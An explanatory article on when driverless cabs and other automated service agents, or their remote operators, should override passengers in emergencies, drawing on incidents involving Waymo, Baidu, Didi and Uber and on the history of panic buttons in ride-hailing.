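# When a driverless cab or other AI service agent should override its passenger in an emergency

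## What does it mean for a driverless service to override its passenger?

A driverless cab is a taxi driven by software. Passengers order it through a phone app, and company staff can look into the cabin and talk through its speakers from a remote office. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading provider in the United States. Tesla and Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, run competing services. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. With that many rides, some passengers will fall ill, pass out or come under threat on the way, and no driver will be there to notice.

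The same thing can happen with a care robot in a bedroom or a chat assistant on a phone. These are all service agents, which are automated systems that serve a person with no human worker present. The operator is the company that runs the service and is legally responsible for it. An override is a protective action that the agent or its operator takes against the passenger's stated wishes, or without an answer when the passenger cannot give one.

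A man gets into a driverless cab alone, late in the evening. Halfway home he has chest pain. "Don't call anyone," he says, "just take me home." Nobody else is in the car to judge how serious it is. He may be having a heart attack, in which case minutes matter, or he may have heartburn that he recognises from the last five times. Perhaps he dreads the ambulance bill, or has a wife at home who is a nurse.

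### Who could act, and what could they see?

Somebody has to hear him first, and in a Waymo that may not happen. Under its privacy policy, Waymo records video inside the car during trips, but it records audio only during voice calls with support staff or when the rider turns on the microphones. A man who mutters that his chest hurts while alone in the car has probably told nobody. His refusal can reach someone only if he has called support or started the car's voice assistant, or if an employee has seen something odd on camera and opened a line.

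The driving software controls the car most directly, but its job is to drive, so it has the least to do with the man's chest problem. It can pull over and alert staff to a collision or an unbuckled seat belt.

Some Waymo cars also carry a voice assistant, Google's Gemini, which is separate from the driving software. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), Gemini stays inactive until the rider presses an icon. It can pass on a spoken request to pull over, but otherwise has no control over the car's movement or route. In *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*, Wong published an earlier prototype's instructions, extracted from Waymo's app. They included "Do not provide emergency assistance" and told the prototype to send the rider to the Support button or to 911, the American emergency number, although its list of tools included one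 for calling support itself. The released version may work differently, but a passenger who speaks to the assistant should not assume that a human is listening.

The humans are the remote assistants, in the broad sense of employees who can see, speak to and sometimes redirect a driverless vehicle from a distance. Waymo uses the term more narrowly and splits the work between teams. Its Remote Assistance agents answer questions from the driving software, such as how to get round an obstruction, and the software may reject their advice. Rider Support talks to passengers, and an Event Response Team handles collisions, police and other serious events. Waymo told California's transport regulator in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) that Rider Support typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds.

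In early 2026, seven companies, including the truck developer Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Waymo reported having about 70 Remote Assistance agents on duty at any time, including its Event Response Team, or roughly one for every 43 cars. These agents do not passively watch the fleet. Tesla's staff can talk with a rider who asks for help, lock or unlock the doors, and change the destination. As a last resort, they can drive the car at up to 10 mph. Zoox's remote staff can see and hear what the driving system does, but they have no access to riders' personal information, so they could not look up the man's name or his next of kin.

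The emergency dispatcher, at the end of the chain, can send an ambulance but cannot see the man. The dispatcher relies on the remote assistant, who relies on what the man says and what the camera shows. Medics can take his pulse, but they may still need the company's help with the vehicle. In its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), Zoox asks emergency crews to reach its staff by phone or through a speaker on the doors, and to treat the people inside as riders who do not speak for Zoox.

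How the remote assistant handles the man's request depends largely on the operator's rules. Waymo writes in its filing that if Rider Support learns of or sees a medical event, agents will help quickly and will, for example, contact 911 "if emergency services need to be dispatched". That passage has no rule for a rider who tells them not to. Legislators have so far focused on other issues. Senator Markey's office announced a bill on where remote staff work, how qualified they are, how fast their connections are and what companies must report.

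### What does the missing driver change?

A taxi driver in the same position has watched the man walk to the car. The driver can smell whisky, see in the mirror whether the man's face has gone grey, and reach back to shake his shoulder. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that remote staff instead have speakers and interior cameras, and that company protocol often requires a call to 911 if the passenger does not stir.

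The uncertainty then travels down the line. Dispatchers in Austin, Texas, treat a motionless passenger as a possible heart attack if the remote assistant cannot tell whether he is breathing. A commander with the local ambulance service said that only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. Most of the rest are presumably false alarms, meaning calls for help where no help was needed. The share of alarms that turn out to be real emergencies is called the positive predictive value, and if a hospital trip is the test of a real emergency, here it is about 3%. (A crude test, since medics can treat people on the spot.)

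A human driver is not always better in an emergency, though. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told the same reporters that the cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know how to respond. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but it has some merit. A taxi driver is busy driving, usually has no medical training, and may mostly want the sick man out of the car. A remote assistant has a procedure to follow and can talk to the passenger without also steering.

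A driverless cab's recordings are also a far better record of a trip than a taxi driver's memory. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) states that the cabin camera records at all times and that support staff watch and listen live "as needed". In its account of a Waymo that stopped with teenagers aboard until police arrived, The Next Web (2026) reported that Waymo staff may review footage after a problem and, in urgent cases, watch a trip live. FindLaw reported that the police were waiting for the cabin video before deciding on charges.

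So once the man with chest pain is on a call with support, the operator probably has a recording of him describing his symptoms and of its employee's reply. If he dies on the way home, that recording will matter a good deal to his family's lawyers. An operator that anticipates this has a reason, mostly unrelated to his welfare, to call an ambulance.

### The graded response

A driverless service has many options between doing nothing and sending an ambulance. A graded response is a fixed order of steps from mild to forceful, each imposing more on the passenger than the last.

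| Step | In the chest-pain case | What it takes from him |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A remote assistant opens the audio line and asks about the pain, his breathing and any history of heart trouble | A minute, and some privacy |
| Warn | The assistant explains that this could be a heart attack, and that silence will mean a call to 911 | Peace of mind, and a little freedom, since a warning is also pressure |
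| Tell a chosen contact | The assistant rings the daughter he named when he signed up | Privacy within his own family, which he cannot get back |
| Call emergency services | Medics come to the car or to his front door | Privacy before strangers, time, and possibly the price of an ambulance |
| Stop or reroute | The cab pulls over to wait for medics, or drives to a hospital | Liberty: he is no longer going where he asked to go |

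Even the first step, opening a voice call, reduces the passenger's privacy in a Waymo, because the call also starts the audio recording.

The middle step exists today mainly for young passengers. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* warns teenagers with their own accounts that the company may contact a parent or guardian if something goes wrong. An adult could agree to something similar through advance consent, which is permission, given while calm, for a later intervention that the person may then resist. A checkbox in the app could record it. It is harder to decide whether that consent should still count when the man is in the back seat objecting to the intervention.

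The last two steps are hard to separate in practice. An ambulance crew has to meet the car somewhere, either where it stops or at the man's house. An older Waymo help page on threats to a passenger's personal security warned that the car may stay where it is until police arrive, so a call for help can stop the ride. The page also told riders that calling 911 through the app alerts support staff, who may then call into the car.

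Rerouting a car does not always override its passenger. Waymo riders can change their destination on the car's screen, so a remote assistant could persuade a passenger to choose the nearest hospital himself. Persuading him takes time, but the decision remains his. If a Tesla employee changes the destination over his objection, that is an override even though the car takes the same road to the same hospital, because he no longer has a say in where it goes.

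How much a stop restricts a passenger's freedom depends partly on whether they can open the doors. Waymo's prototype assistant was scripted to tell riders to pull the interior handle once to unlock the door and again to open it. Zoox passengers can open the curbside doors from the touchscreen when the vehicle is parked somewhere safe, and can use an emergency handle as a last resort. A passenger can therefore get out of a stopped cab, but that is little help to a man with chest pain who is alone at midnight on a street he does not know.

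### Four situations

Small changes to the story produce quite different problems.

**The passenger cannot respond.** Suppose the man slumps over before he has said anything. The service has no refusal to override, but it may not know whether he is dying or asleep. Operators' rules are clearest for this case. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* says that after a collision, the car stops and opens a line to support, and Tesla calls 911 if nobody answers. Such a call often leads to a welfare check, a visit by police or medics to see whether a person is safe. The decision is harder if the man first says "don't call anyone" and then goes quiet. His last known wish is clear, but he may have expressed it assuming he would stay conscious.

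**The passenger refuses help.** This is the original case, and much depends on the man's capacity, which is his ability to understand, weigh and communicate this decision at this moment. Pain, drink or fear can weaken capacity without removing it, and a foolish choice does not prove that he lacks it. Philosophers call it soft paternalism to protect a person whose choice is uninformed or impaired, and hard paternalism when the choice is informed and free. A remote assistant has to guess from a voice and a camera image which kind an override would be.

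The law may also limit the operator's freedom to do what the passenger wants. A duty to rescue is a legal obligation to help a person in danger or to call for help. A mandated reporter must by law report suspected abuse or danger, regardless of what the person concerned wants. Whether either applies to a cab company is a separate question from whether the passenger is thinking clearly.

**The passenger endangers others.** Suppose the man is now hitting the passenger next to him. Whether he consents to protection no longer matters, because someone else needs it. Waymo's wording is much firmer here than in the medical passage, which leaves more to the agent's judgement. Waymo told the regulator that if Rider Support learns of or sees potentially criminal behaviour by a rider during a trip, it will end the trip so that the car can pull over, and will call 911. The passenger with chest pain is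 less of a danger to others in a driverless cab than almost anywhere else on the road. If he were driving himself home, the risk of his blacking out at the wheel would be a strong reason to stop him, whatever he wanted.

**The passenger begs for an action the vehicle will not take.** Suppose the man's pain gets worse and he changes his mind. He now wants the car to stop immediately in the fast lane, or to run every red light to the hospital. He is asking for more than the vehicle's safety rules allow, whereas in the other three situations the worry is that the operator will do too much. Zoox tells riders that the car "may not pull over immediately" and will do so only when conditions are safe. Waymo's prototype assistant was meant to answer requests to go faster by explaining that it could not control the speed. Those rules are sensible on an ordinary night, but they may seem less sensible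 to a passenger who wants to drive off while strangers pound on the windows and one of them stands in front of the car.

A panic feature, a button or command that lets a passenger summon help or stop the vehicle, only partly fills the gap. The illuminated Emergency Call Button above the seats in a Zoox calls Zoox Support, not 911, and the manual warns of a possible short delay before the call connects. Staff can then request that the car pull over, bring in emergency services, or both. A frightened passenger who thinks the button calls an ambulance directly may lose time finding out that it doesn't.

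## What have driverless cabs done when a passenger was in trouble?

The man with chest pain is hypothetical, but driverless cabs have had plenty of real trouble. One passenger gave birth. Two boys fired a toy gun out of the window, and strangers smashed the windscreen while another passenger sat in the front seat. In Wuhan, China, about a hundred cars stopped on the same evening, and some riders were stuck in the road for well over an hour as lorries passed.

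### A birth on the way to hospital

On 8 December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo on the way to the University of California, San Francisco, medical center. Transport Topics' *Woman Has Baby in Waymo Self-Driving Taxi in San Francisco* reports that the company's Rider Support team detected "unusual activity" in the car, called her and alerted 911. The car kept going and brought mother and baby safely to the hospital ahead of the emergency services. Waymo said this was not the first birth in one of its taxis.

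The outcome was very good, but the staff also had an easy decision. The passenger wanted to go to hospital and the car was already taking her there, so nobody had to stop it or change its route. If she had been on her way to her sister's house, the staff would have had to choose between persuading her to change the destination, changing it for her, and stopping to wait for an ambulance. In this case, stopping for an ambulance might well have delayed her arrival at the hospital, but it would have brought someone who could help if the birth went wrong.

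Waymo declined to explain how it knew something was wrong. If its current limits on sound recording applied then, the first clue was probably something on camera. The hospital confirmed that mother and child had arrived, but the mother gave no interviews, so the public has only the company's account of the rescue. Waymo did not say whether she wanted the 911 call or whether anyone asked her before making it.

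### Two boys and a toy gun

Waymo's staff intervened far more forcefully in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, on 6 July 2026. At about 2:10 p.m., a Waymo representative called the police to report two apparently drunk people shooting out of one of its cars. According to the fullest account of the call, KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), the caller said the passengers were raising and lowering a black firearm, passing it back and forth and hiding it from passers-by, and that it had been seen to recoil. Phan's *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that someone at the company watched in real time and kept the police informed.

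The car pulled into a shopping-centre car park, where about half a dozen officers surrounded it. Some had stun guns, and they had a police dog. They carried out a high-risk stop, the procedure for a car whose occupants may be armed. Inside they found two 15-year-old boys, an open container of alcohol and a toy gun, apparently painted over, that fires soft gel pellets. Nobody was hurt, and the police made no arrests. They handed the boys to their parents and left the district attorney to decide on charges.

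Calling the police was probably right, given what the staff could see. Firing a gun from a moving car endangers other people, and that danger far outweighs the passengers' wishes. Jeanine Luna, the police spokesperson, told reporters that even gel pellets can be dangerous when someone fires them from a moving vehicle. But the gun was not a real firearm, and this was the fact that mattered most to the officers, who would approach two teenagers very differently if they had heard that it could be a toy. It is unclear how much doubt the caller conveyed. In KTVU's summary, the passengers fired "what appeared to be a gun", while in Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), Luna says that the police received a report of a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle.

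None of the accounts mentions a milder step, such as a voice over the speaker telling the boys to put down what looked like a gun. A decent argument for skipping that step is that an armed passenger might run or start shooting if warned. But that argument depends on the gun being real, and a warning might have been an easy way to find out.

The reports also differ on how free the boys were to leave. According to *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026), Luna told the Associated Press that they "were not locked in". Luna also told NPR that they had every right to get out. But Luna told Phan's station that Waymo had "used a ruse", telling the passengers that the car was having trouble so that officers could get into position. *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police*, from 97.1 The River, relays the same story from another local station. Stumpf's *Don't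 Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* says the police and Waymo tricked the boys together, but Luna attributed the ruse to Waymo. Ding asked Waymo whether the boys knew why the car was pulling over and got no answer. The evidence for the ruse therefore comes largely from one police spokesperson, though one who was praising Waymo at the time and had no obvious reason to invent it.

Both claims can be true. The doors could be opened, and the boys stayed in the car, quite possibly because they thought they were waiting out a breakdown. Passengers who don't know that the police are coming have no reason to use the door handle, so a lie can keep them in the car almost as well as a lock. There was a case for lying here, because two drunk people with a real gun might otherwise have run into a shopping centre. Telling the man with chest pain that the car has a fault while an ambulance is on its way would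 be much harder to justify. Staff also sometimes need riders to believe them about a real breakdown, and anyone who has read about San Mateo now has a reason to doubt them.

The police announced the stop in a Facebook post that asked parents whether they knew where their teenagers were, and joked that Waymo did. Some of the comments were uneasy. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, told NPR that people tend to assume a car is private when nobody else is in it, and that the cameras are easy to overlook. She thought the post might leave riders wondering what triggers a call to the police. Stumpf partly answers that question, reporting that Waymo gives riders hanging out of windows as an example of when it would open a live feed. A bystander's photographs showed the boys doing this, but Waymo has not confirmed that this is why staff looked.

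Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, raised the issue of informed consent. It is unclear how much passengers are reminded that they are being observed, and Acquisti thinks most likely nobody tells them everything the company will do with the data. Acquisti accepts that carriers may have duties to report danger or protect people, but worries that companies will use those duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data about everyone, for purposes they have yet to name. Acquisti also disputes that driverless cars have to monitor people at all, because companies could build in existing privacy-preserving technology.

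The security expert Bruce Schneier defended some supervision. A taxi driver watches the back seat in the mirror and would tell a couple having sex there to stop, and Schneier said most Uber cars already have a camera on the back seat. Waymo also has a strong interest in protecting its vehicles and will want to check the footage if one comes back with slashed cushions.

The mirror comparison, however, supports only a live look at a passenger who seems to be in trouble, because a glance in a mirror leaves no record. Acquisti's main complaint is about what the company collects and keeps, and Schneier's only justification for that is the company's interest in protecting its upholstery. An operator could accept both arguments by letting staff look when something seems wrong and deleting the recording soon after an uneventful ride.

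The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) reports that California's transport regulator had already asked Waymo for more detail on how it handles emergencies and keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars. Waymo could not charge for rides in its newest model until the regulator finished its review.

### Strangers in front of the car

In September 2024, a woman who gives her name as Amina V. was taking a Waymo through San Francisco to a hair appointment when a man stepped in front of it at a red light. He left, came back with a friend, and the two stood in the road demanding her phone number. The car stayed stopped while they were there. She told KQED that the display showed a message that help would come shortly, and that she was afraid more men would gather. The encounter lasted a few minutes.

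Even after the men had gone, the car stayed where it was until she pressed the support button. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that the staff seemed to know about the problem already and told her they had seen it through the cameras. They asked whether she was all right and whether she wanted the police, and accepted her answer when she declined. They called again near the end of the trip and once more hours later, when they offered her a free ride.

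Her case is the clearest example in these incidents of a passenger refusing help and the operator accepting the refusal. The refusal was easy to respect because the men had left and nothing suggested that she was unfit to decide. Earlier, she had wanted the car to drive away, but that option was not available.

Waymo told Jalopnik that a threatened rider can call 911 or support, change the destination, or ask the car to pull over. None of these helps much when a man is standing against the front bumper. The car can't drive to a new destination while he blocks it, and pulling over doesn't help a rider who wants to get away.

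In ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*, Robert Moreno recalls a rainy night when someone tried to cover the car's sensors. He said the couple could have run away if they had been on foot, and could at least have made sure the doors were locked if they had been in their own car. Support staff talked to them until the person wandered off, and Waymo later wrote that it advises riders to "remain inside the vehicle" during an attack. That is often sensible, since a locked car offers more protection than a pavement. Getting out would have been much more dangerous for the rider in Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, which describes a man who grabbed at the stopped car's door handle, waved a knife and then shrugged and walked away.

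The advice works less well when attackers are breaking in through the windows. Late on 9 May 2026, two men in San Francisco's Marina District stopped a Waymo with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), the car stayed still after one of them grabbed the bumper, and remote support declined Watson's request to move it while the men climbed on it and smashed its windows. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn. He thought the men would kill him. He may have been cut by the glass, and he later sought therapy.

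In this case the staff knew about the danger and were talking to the victim, so better detection would not have helped. The obstacle was how cautiously the car, or the people supervising it, would act with a person so close to the bumper. There are good reasons for that caution. A car that pushes past people in its way would sooner or later injure somebody harmless, such as a drunk or a confused child, and if passengers could order it forward, some would do so out of impatience. A human driver in Watson's seat might have reversed hard and accepted the risk of hurting someone, and many people would forgive that. No operator has yet announced that its cars will do the same.

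Video from a cab seems easier to obtain when it would be used against a rider than when it would help one. The video from Watson's car might show whether it could have backed away safely, but Waymo refused to give it to him, saying he had no proper legal justification for asking. Waymo promises Californians access to their personal information in its privacy policy, with exceptions. The police recorded the attack as "malicious mischief" and, Barmann reports, could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. In San Mateo, however, the police were expecting to review the cabin video of two passengers whom the company had reported.

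There is little sign that the vehicles' behaviour has changed since Amina V.'s ride in 2024. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (November 2026) relayed reports of a man who hems the cars in with orange traffic cones and throws eggs at them. Waymo counts at least 30 such attacks. The report doesn't mention riders inside, and prosecutors declined to file criminal charges, treating it as a civil matter. A few cones are still enough to hold a Waymo in place, and anyone who wanted to trap a passenger could have learned that from the news.

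### When the cab is the emergency

Unlike in the incidents above, the operator's own systems were not working in Wuhan. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping in the road. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions and a suspected system failure that set off safety stops. The police said that at least 100 cars had stopped and that nobody was injured. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) adds that the cars often stopped in the fast lane and that witnesses saw at least three accidents.

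When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some passengers struggled to get help. A man named Lu was stuck on the city's Third Ring Road for nearly two hours while large trucks passed on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, Lu calls the car's SOS system useless, and his video shows his calls to the number on the rear screen being cut off repeatedly. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* quotes a rider stuck on an overpass who got through only after repeated calls. Each person who answered promised that a specialist was on the way, but after 10:30 the company cancelled the order while the rider was still on the overpass.

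The emergency button did not get passengers out. Courthouse News reports that one passenger saw a message on the screen promising staff within five minutes, then pressed the button and heard that they were coming. Nobody had turned up, so the passenger opened the door and left. Another passenger pressed the SOS button in the app and got a notice that it was unavailable. "So then what exactly is the SOS for?" that rider asked, according to Futurism. An SOS button that connects to the operator is likely to fail when the operator's systems fail and every passenger presses it at once.

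Here, too, the doors were unlocked. Some riders walked home. Others saw the traffic, stayed in their seats and called the police, according to a traffic officer quoted by GDN Online. Like the boys in San Mateo, they were free to leave, but that freedom was of little use on an elevated road at night. An older Waymo help page gives the same instruction that the Wuhan riders saw on their screens, to stay in the car with the seat belt fastened and wait for help. This is good advice if someone answers when riders call for help.

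Baidu did not respond to reporters. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. An analyst in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* called for stronger backup systems and clearer regulation.

In the United States, Waymo's cars also stalled in large numbers during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, and again on 4 July 2026, when the mayor complained that they had got stuck in traffic lanes and blocked key streets. In a stoppage the size of Wuhan's, the stalled cars would outnumber Waymo's 70 or so Remote Assistance agents. Stalled cars can also keep help from reaching people who aren't passengers. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that got stuck sideways during a U-turn near a mass shooting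 in Austin and blocked an ambulance.

Occasionally a cab keeps going when it should stop. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding along Highway 101 towards San Francisco when his Waymo drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up, with police following behind. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) calls it a terrifying experience. A rule that the cab should always stop when something seems wrong would have helped Slade but not Lu, whose car had already stopped in the middle of a ring road.

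### What nobody counts

Operators have sometimes intervened too readily and sometimes done too little. In San Mateo, Waymo brought armed police to two boys with a toy. In the Marina, it left a terrified man in a stationary car, and in Wuhan, Baidu could barely answer calls. Making staff quicker to intervene would not fix all of these problems. It would lead to more stops like the one in San Mateo, and it would not have helped Watson, whose car stayed put while he was asking for help.

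These incidents also can't show which kind of failure is more common, because they became public largely by chance. Waymo willingly discussed the baby, the San Mateo police posted about the teenagers, Amina V. was filming, and Watson went to a newspaper. A passenger who got an ambulance in time would probably never make the news, and neither would one who told support "I'm fine" and then collapsed at home.

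Operators don't appear to publish the figures that would settle much of this. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, and in September 2026 it estimated that it had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles (Waymo, 2026). There is no similar count of how often staff open a line to a passenger in distress, call 911 or stop a car, how many passengers object, or how many of the alarms are real. When Waymo called incidents like Amina V.'s "exceedingly rare", it said it was giving about 100,000 rides a week but did not say how many rides strangers had blocked. The figure for sleeping riders in Austin came from the local ambulance service, not an operator.

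## What have panic buttons in ride-hailing and public transport taught?

With a panic button, unlike an override, the passenger decides that there is an emergency and the operator is supposed to do as asked. Ride-hailing companies with human drivers have offered these buttons for about a decade and over billions of trips, so their record is much longer than that of driverless cabs. In their worst cases, the danger was usually the driver. A driverless cab removes that danger, but somebody still has to respond when the button is pressed, and a frightened passenger still has to be able to reach it. The button also wouldn't help the man with chest pain, because he wouldn't press it.

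### Didi and the friend who called seven times

On the afternoon of 24 August 2018, a 20-year-old woman surnamed Zhao got into a car in Zhejiang province, eastern China. She had booked it through Hitch, a car-pooling service run by Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company. Within three hours, the driver had raped her and stabbed her to death. Another Hitch driver had killed a flight attendant three months earlier.

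Zhao managed to ask for help. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2018) reports that about an hour into the ride she texted friends that the driver had taken her into deserted mountains. One friend said he contacted Didi's customer service seven times that afternoon, and that staff kept telling him they had "no authority" to act. Zhao's family and friends also asked for the car's number plate to give to the police. They told Sixth Tone that Didi refused on privacy grounds. When the police asked for the driver's details, they waited nearly two hours. Meanwhile, the car had gone far off its suggested route without setting off any alarm at Didi.

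The company had also received a warning the day before. Another passenger had complained that the same driver took her down a remote road and followed her after she got out. Customer service promised to follow up within two hours but never did, according to Fortune (2018). A Didi contractor gave Caixin Global a partial explanation. Frontline staff typed keywords from each complaint into a database, and words such as "rape" were supposed to send a case straight to security experts. But so many reports came in, and so many were wrong, that a detail in any one complaint got little attention. In a statement quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2018), Didi blamed its slow response to the earlier complaint and its "cumbersome and rigid" way of sharing information with the police.

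Didi's privacy rule was reasonable, because a caller who claims to be a worried friend may be a violent ex-husband trying to find out where the passenger is going. But staff can act on a tip without telling the caller anything. They can ring the passenger, look at the route and send the number plate to the police. The same problem could easily come up in a driverless cab. Suppose the man with chest pain texts his daughter, and she calls support. The remote assistant can open the audio line and ask her father how he feels without telling her where the car is. But the assistant needs permission to do that on a stranger's word, and Didi's phone staff had no such permission.

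### How many taps should it take?

After the murder, Didi suspended Hitch indefinitely and stopped its late-night services for a week while it added safety features. These included audio recording on its Express and Premier trips, a daily safety test for drivers and an improved button for contacting the police. TechNode (2018) reported that the first tap opened a page with the car's details and location, and the passenger had to tap again to call or text the police, although the button's Chinese name implied that one tap would call them. Didi defended this by saying that the vast majority of users only "test" the button, tapping once and going no further, but it did not give a percentage.

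This seems like a good reason for a second tap. Android phones in Britain have since gained a shortcut that calls 999, the emergency number, when someone presses the power button five times or more, which can easily happen in a pocket. Cleveland Police's *Android phone feature leads to increase in abandoned 999 calls* (2023) reported over 1,000 more abandoned calls in May 2023 than in May 2022, and the force believed the shortcut was one of the causes. A second tap delays a frightened passenger by perhaps a second and spares the police many accidental calls.

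A bigger problem was that the driver could overhear a passenger after she tapped the button. Sixth Tone's *Didi to Further Improve 'Call Police' Feature After Customer Complaint* (2018) reports that on 7 September 2018, a driver in Guangzhou at first refused to let a passenger out after an argument. She complained that the police feature required her to say aloud where she was and what car she was in, within earshot of the driver. Such a feature is close to useless when the person threatening the passenger can hear her. Uber later let users text the police discreetly in some countries, which is a better answer. In a driverless cab, the person listening would be a fellow passenger or a man at the window, and if the cab asked aloud "do you need the police?", it could make things worse.

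Connecting the button directly to the police was also hard. A police insider quoted in Huanqiu's *公安专家:滴滴实现“一键报警”并非那么简单* said that China's police network has no physical connection to outside networks, so the police would have to lay and run a dedicated line to Didi's database. The source also thought Chinese law was unclear on whether a company could report a crime on a customer's behalf. Any call a remote assistant makes for a silent passenger is roughly this kind of report.

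Didi's published complaint figures count calls about safety rather than presses of the button. *China's Didi Chuxing Logs 80,000 Safety Alerts in First Quarter* (Zhang, 2019) reports more than 80,000 such calls in three months. Didi classed 35% as false complaints and confirmed a violation of the law in 121. If only a confirmed offence counts as a real emergency, the positive predictive value is about 0.15%, far below even the 3% for sleeping riders in Austin. That test is too strict, since a fight can be dangerous without ending in a confirmed offence. Still, the low rate helps explain how staff who had read thousands of trivial complaints could overlook the one about Zhao's driver.

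### India made the button compulsory

In December 2014 an Uber driver raped a passenger in Delhi. The next year Uber added a panic button to its app in India, the first country where it offered one. The Better India's *All Cabs And Buses Have to Install GPS, Panic Buttons, Says Govt* reports a November 2016 government rule requiring buses, taxis and other public transport vehicles to carry a location tracker and at least one emergency button. The rule exempted auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis, though some in Delhi carried the equipment anyway.

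Several years into Delhi's panic-button project, inspectors from the city's anti-corruption bureau tried the buttons at random in buses, taxis and auto-rickshaws and got no response from the control room, according to Lokmat Times' *Panic buttons in Delhi buses, taxis fail to serve purpose*. They found no well-equipped control room for the alarms, although drivers of taxis and auto-rickshaws were still paying maintenance charges. They also found that the control room had not logged a single complaint from a panic button since the project began. In a city of Delhi's size, children playing with the buttons should have set off a steady stream of alarms, so a count of zero suggests that the signals were not getting through.

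Telangana Today's *Panic buttons in Delhi buses, taxis fail to serve purpose* (2023) dates the audit to the summer of 2023. The audit was part of a political fight in which opposition politicians alleged a scam and the Delhi government told NDTV that all its safety measures were working. The government's answer is hard to believe, because an Indian Express reporter took 50 Uber rides in Delhi over a month and found active panic buttons in only seven of the cars, as Open Magazine's *Touch and Go* recounts.

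Other parts of India have had similar problems to Delhi's. In Bengaluru, drivers must show that they have fitted the device before they can renew their vehicle's registration. The News Minute's *Costly but useless* reports that cab drivers said they were charged for it. One of them, Vijay, decided not to install it because "the device is not working in any case". India TV's *Panic Button* reports that in December 2025 the state of Maharashtra ordered officials to check the buttons in its buses and cabs after complaints that some did nothing.

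False alarms may be one reason panic buttons go unanswered. In Millennium Post's *GPS in autos fail to work*, auto-rickshaw drivers in Delhi said the transport department had blocked the service because passengers, mainly children, kept pressing the button needlessly. This is only the drivers' account, but it is believable. A control room that receives mostly false alarms has good reason to stop answering, and then it misses the real calls too.

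An unanswered button is arguably worse than no button, because a passenger may waste her one chance to get help on it when she could have called the police. The riders stranded in Wuhan at least had phones and plenty of time. India's rule put a lot of hardware in vehicles, and inspectors found the fault by pressing the button and waiting. Regulators of driverless cabs could do the same. One official could check Waymo's 60-second answering time in a few dozen cars over a weekend, preferably including Saturday night.

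### Uber's button, check-in and risk score

Uber's emergency button, introduced in the United States in May 2018, displays the passenger's location and the car's make, model and number plate, so that the passenger can read them out to the 911 dispatcher. According to Fortune (2018), Uber was also testing a version in six cities that sent these details to the dispatcher automatically. Lyft, its main American rival, has a similar button. A survey in *Ridesharing and Taxi Safety* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), suggests that passengers rely far more on checks made before the ride, such as comparing the number plate with the one in the app. Over 95% of the 267 people asked about these checks had used at least one in the past year. Neither company appears to publish how often riders press the emergency button, or how many presses are accidental.

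Uber also tries to detect trouble without waiting for someone to press a button. It says its RideCheck feature detects long stops, unexpected routes and possible crashes, then messages both rider and driver through the app. This is the mildest step of a graded response, and RideCheck would have had something to detect on Zhao's ride. Its weakness is that a driver who means harm also gets the message and learns that the company has noticed, which might stop him or prompt him to take the passenger's phone.

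Uber's most ambitious tool, Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, works before the ride begins. It scores possible driver-rider pairings for the risk of assault or conflict so that the app can avoid the riskiest ones. heise online's *Uber* reports that the system dates from 2018 and correctly predicted 15% of sexual assaults, but that a 2024 internal document showed it was still arranging rides it had classed as high-risk. In SAN's *Court filings cite 400K sexual misconduct reports; Uber defends safety record*, Uber responds that the scoring is imperfect but contributed to a 10% fall in reports of sexual assault.

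Jaylynn Dean took one of those high-risk rides in Tempe, Arizona, in November 2023. The system scored her trip at 0.81 out of 1, above the average for late-night rides in the Phoenix area, according to Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*. Her lawsuit alleged that the driver, Hassan Turay, stopped partway, got into the back seat and raped her. Turay admitted in a deposition that she had been unable to consent. The Independent reports that Uber had flagged the ride in its records shortly before pickup, partly because she was a woman travelling alone at night, and that nobody warned her. An Uber executive testified that notifying riders in such cases would be "impractical", according to Newser.

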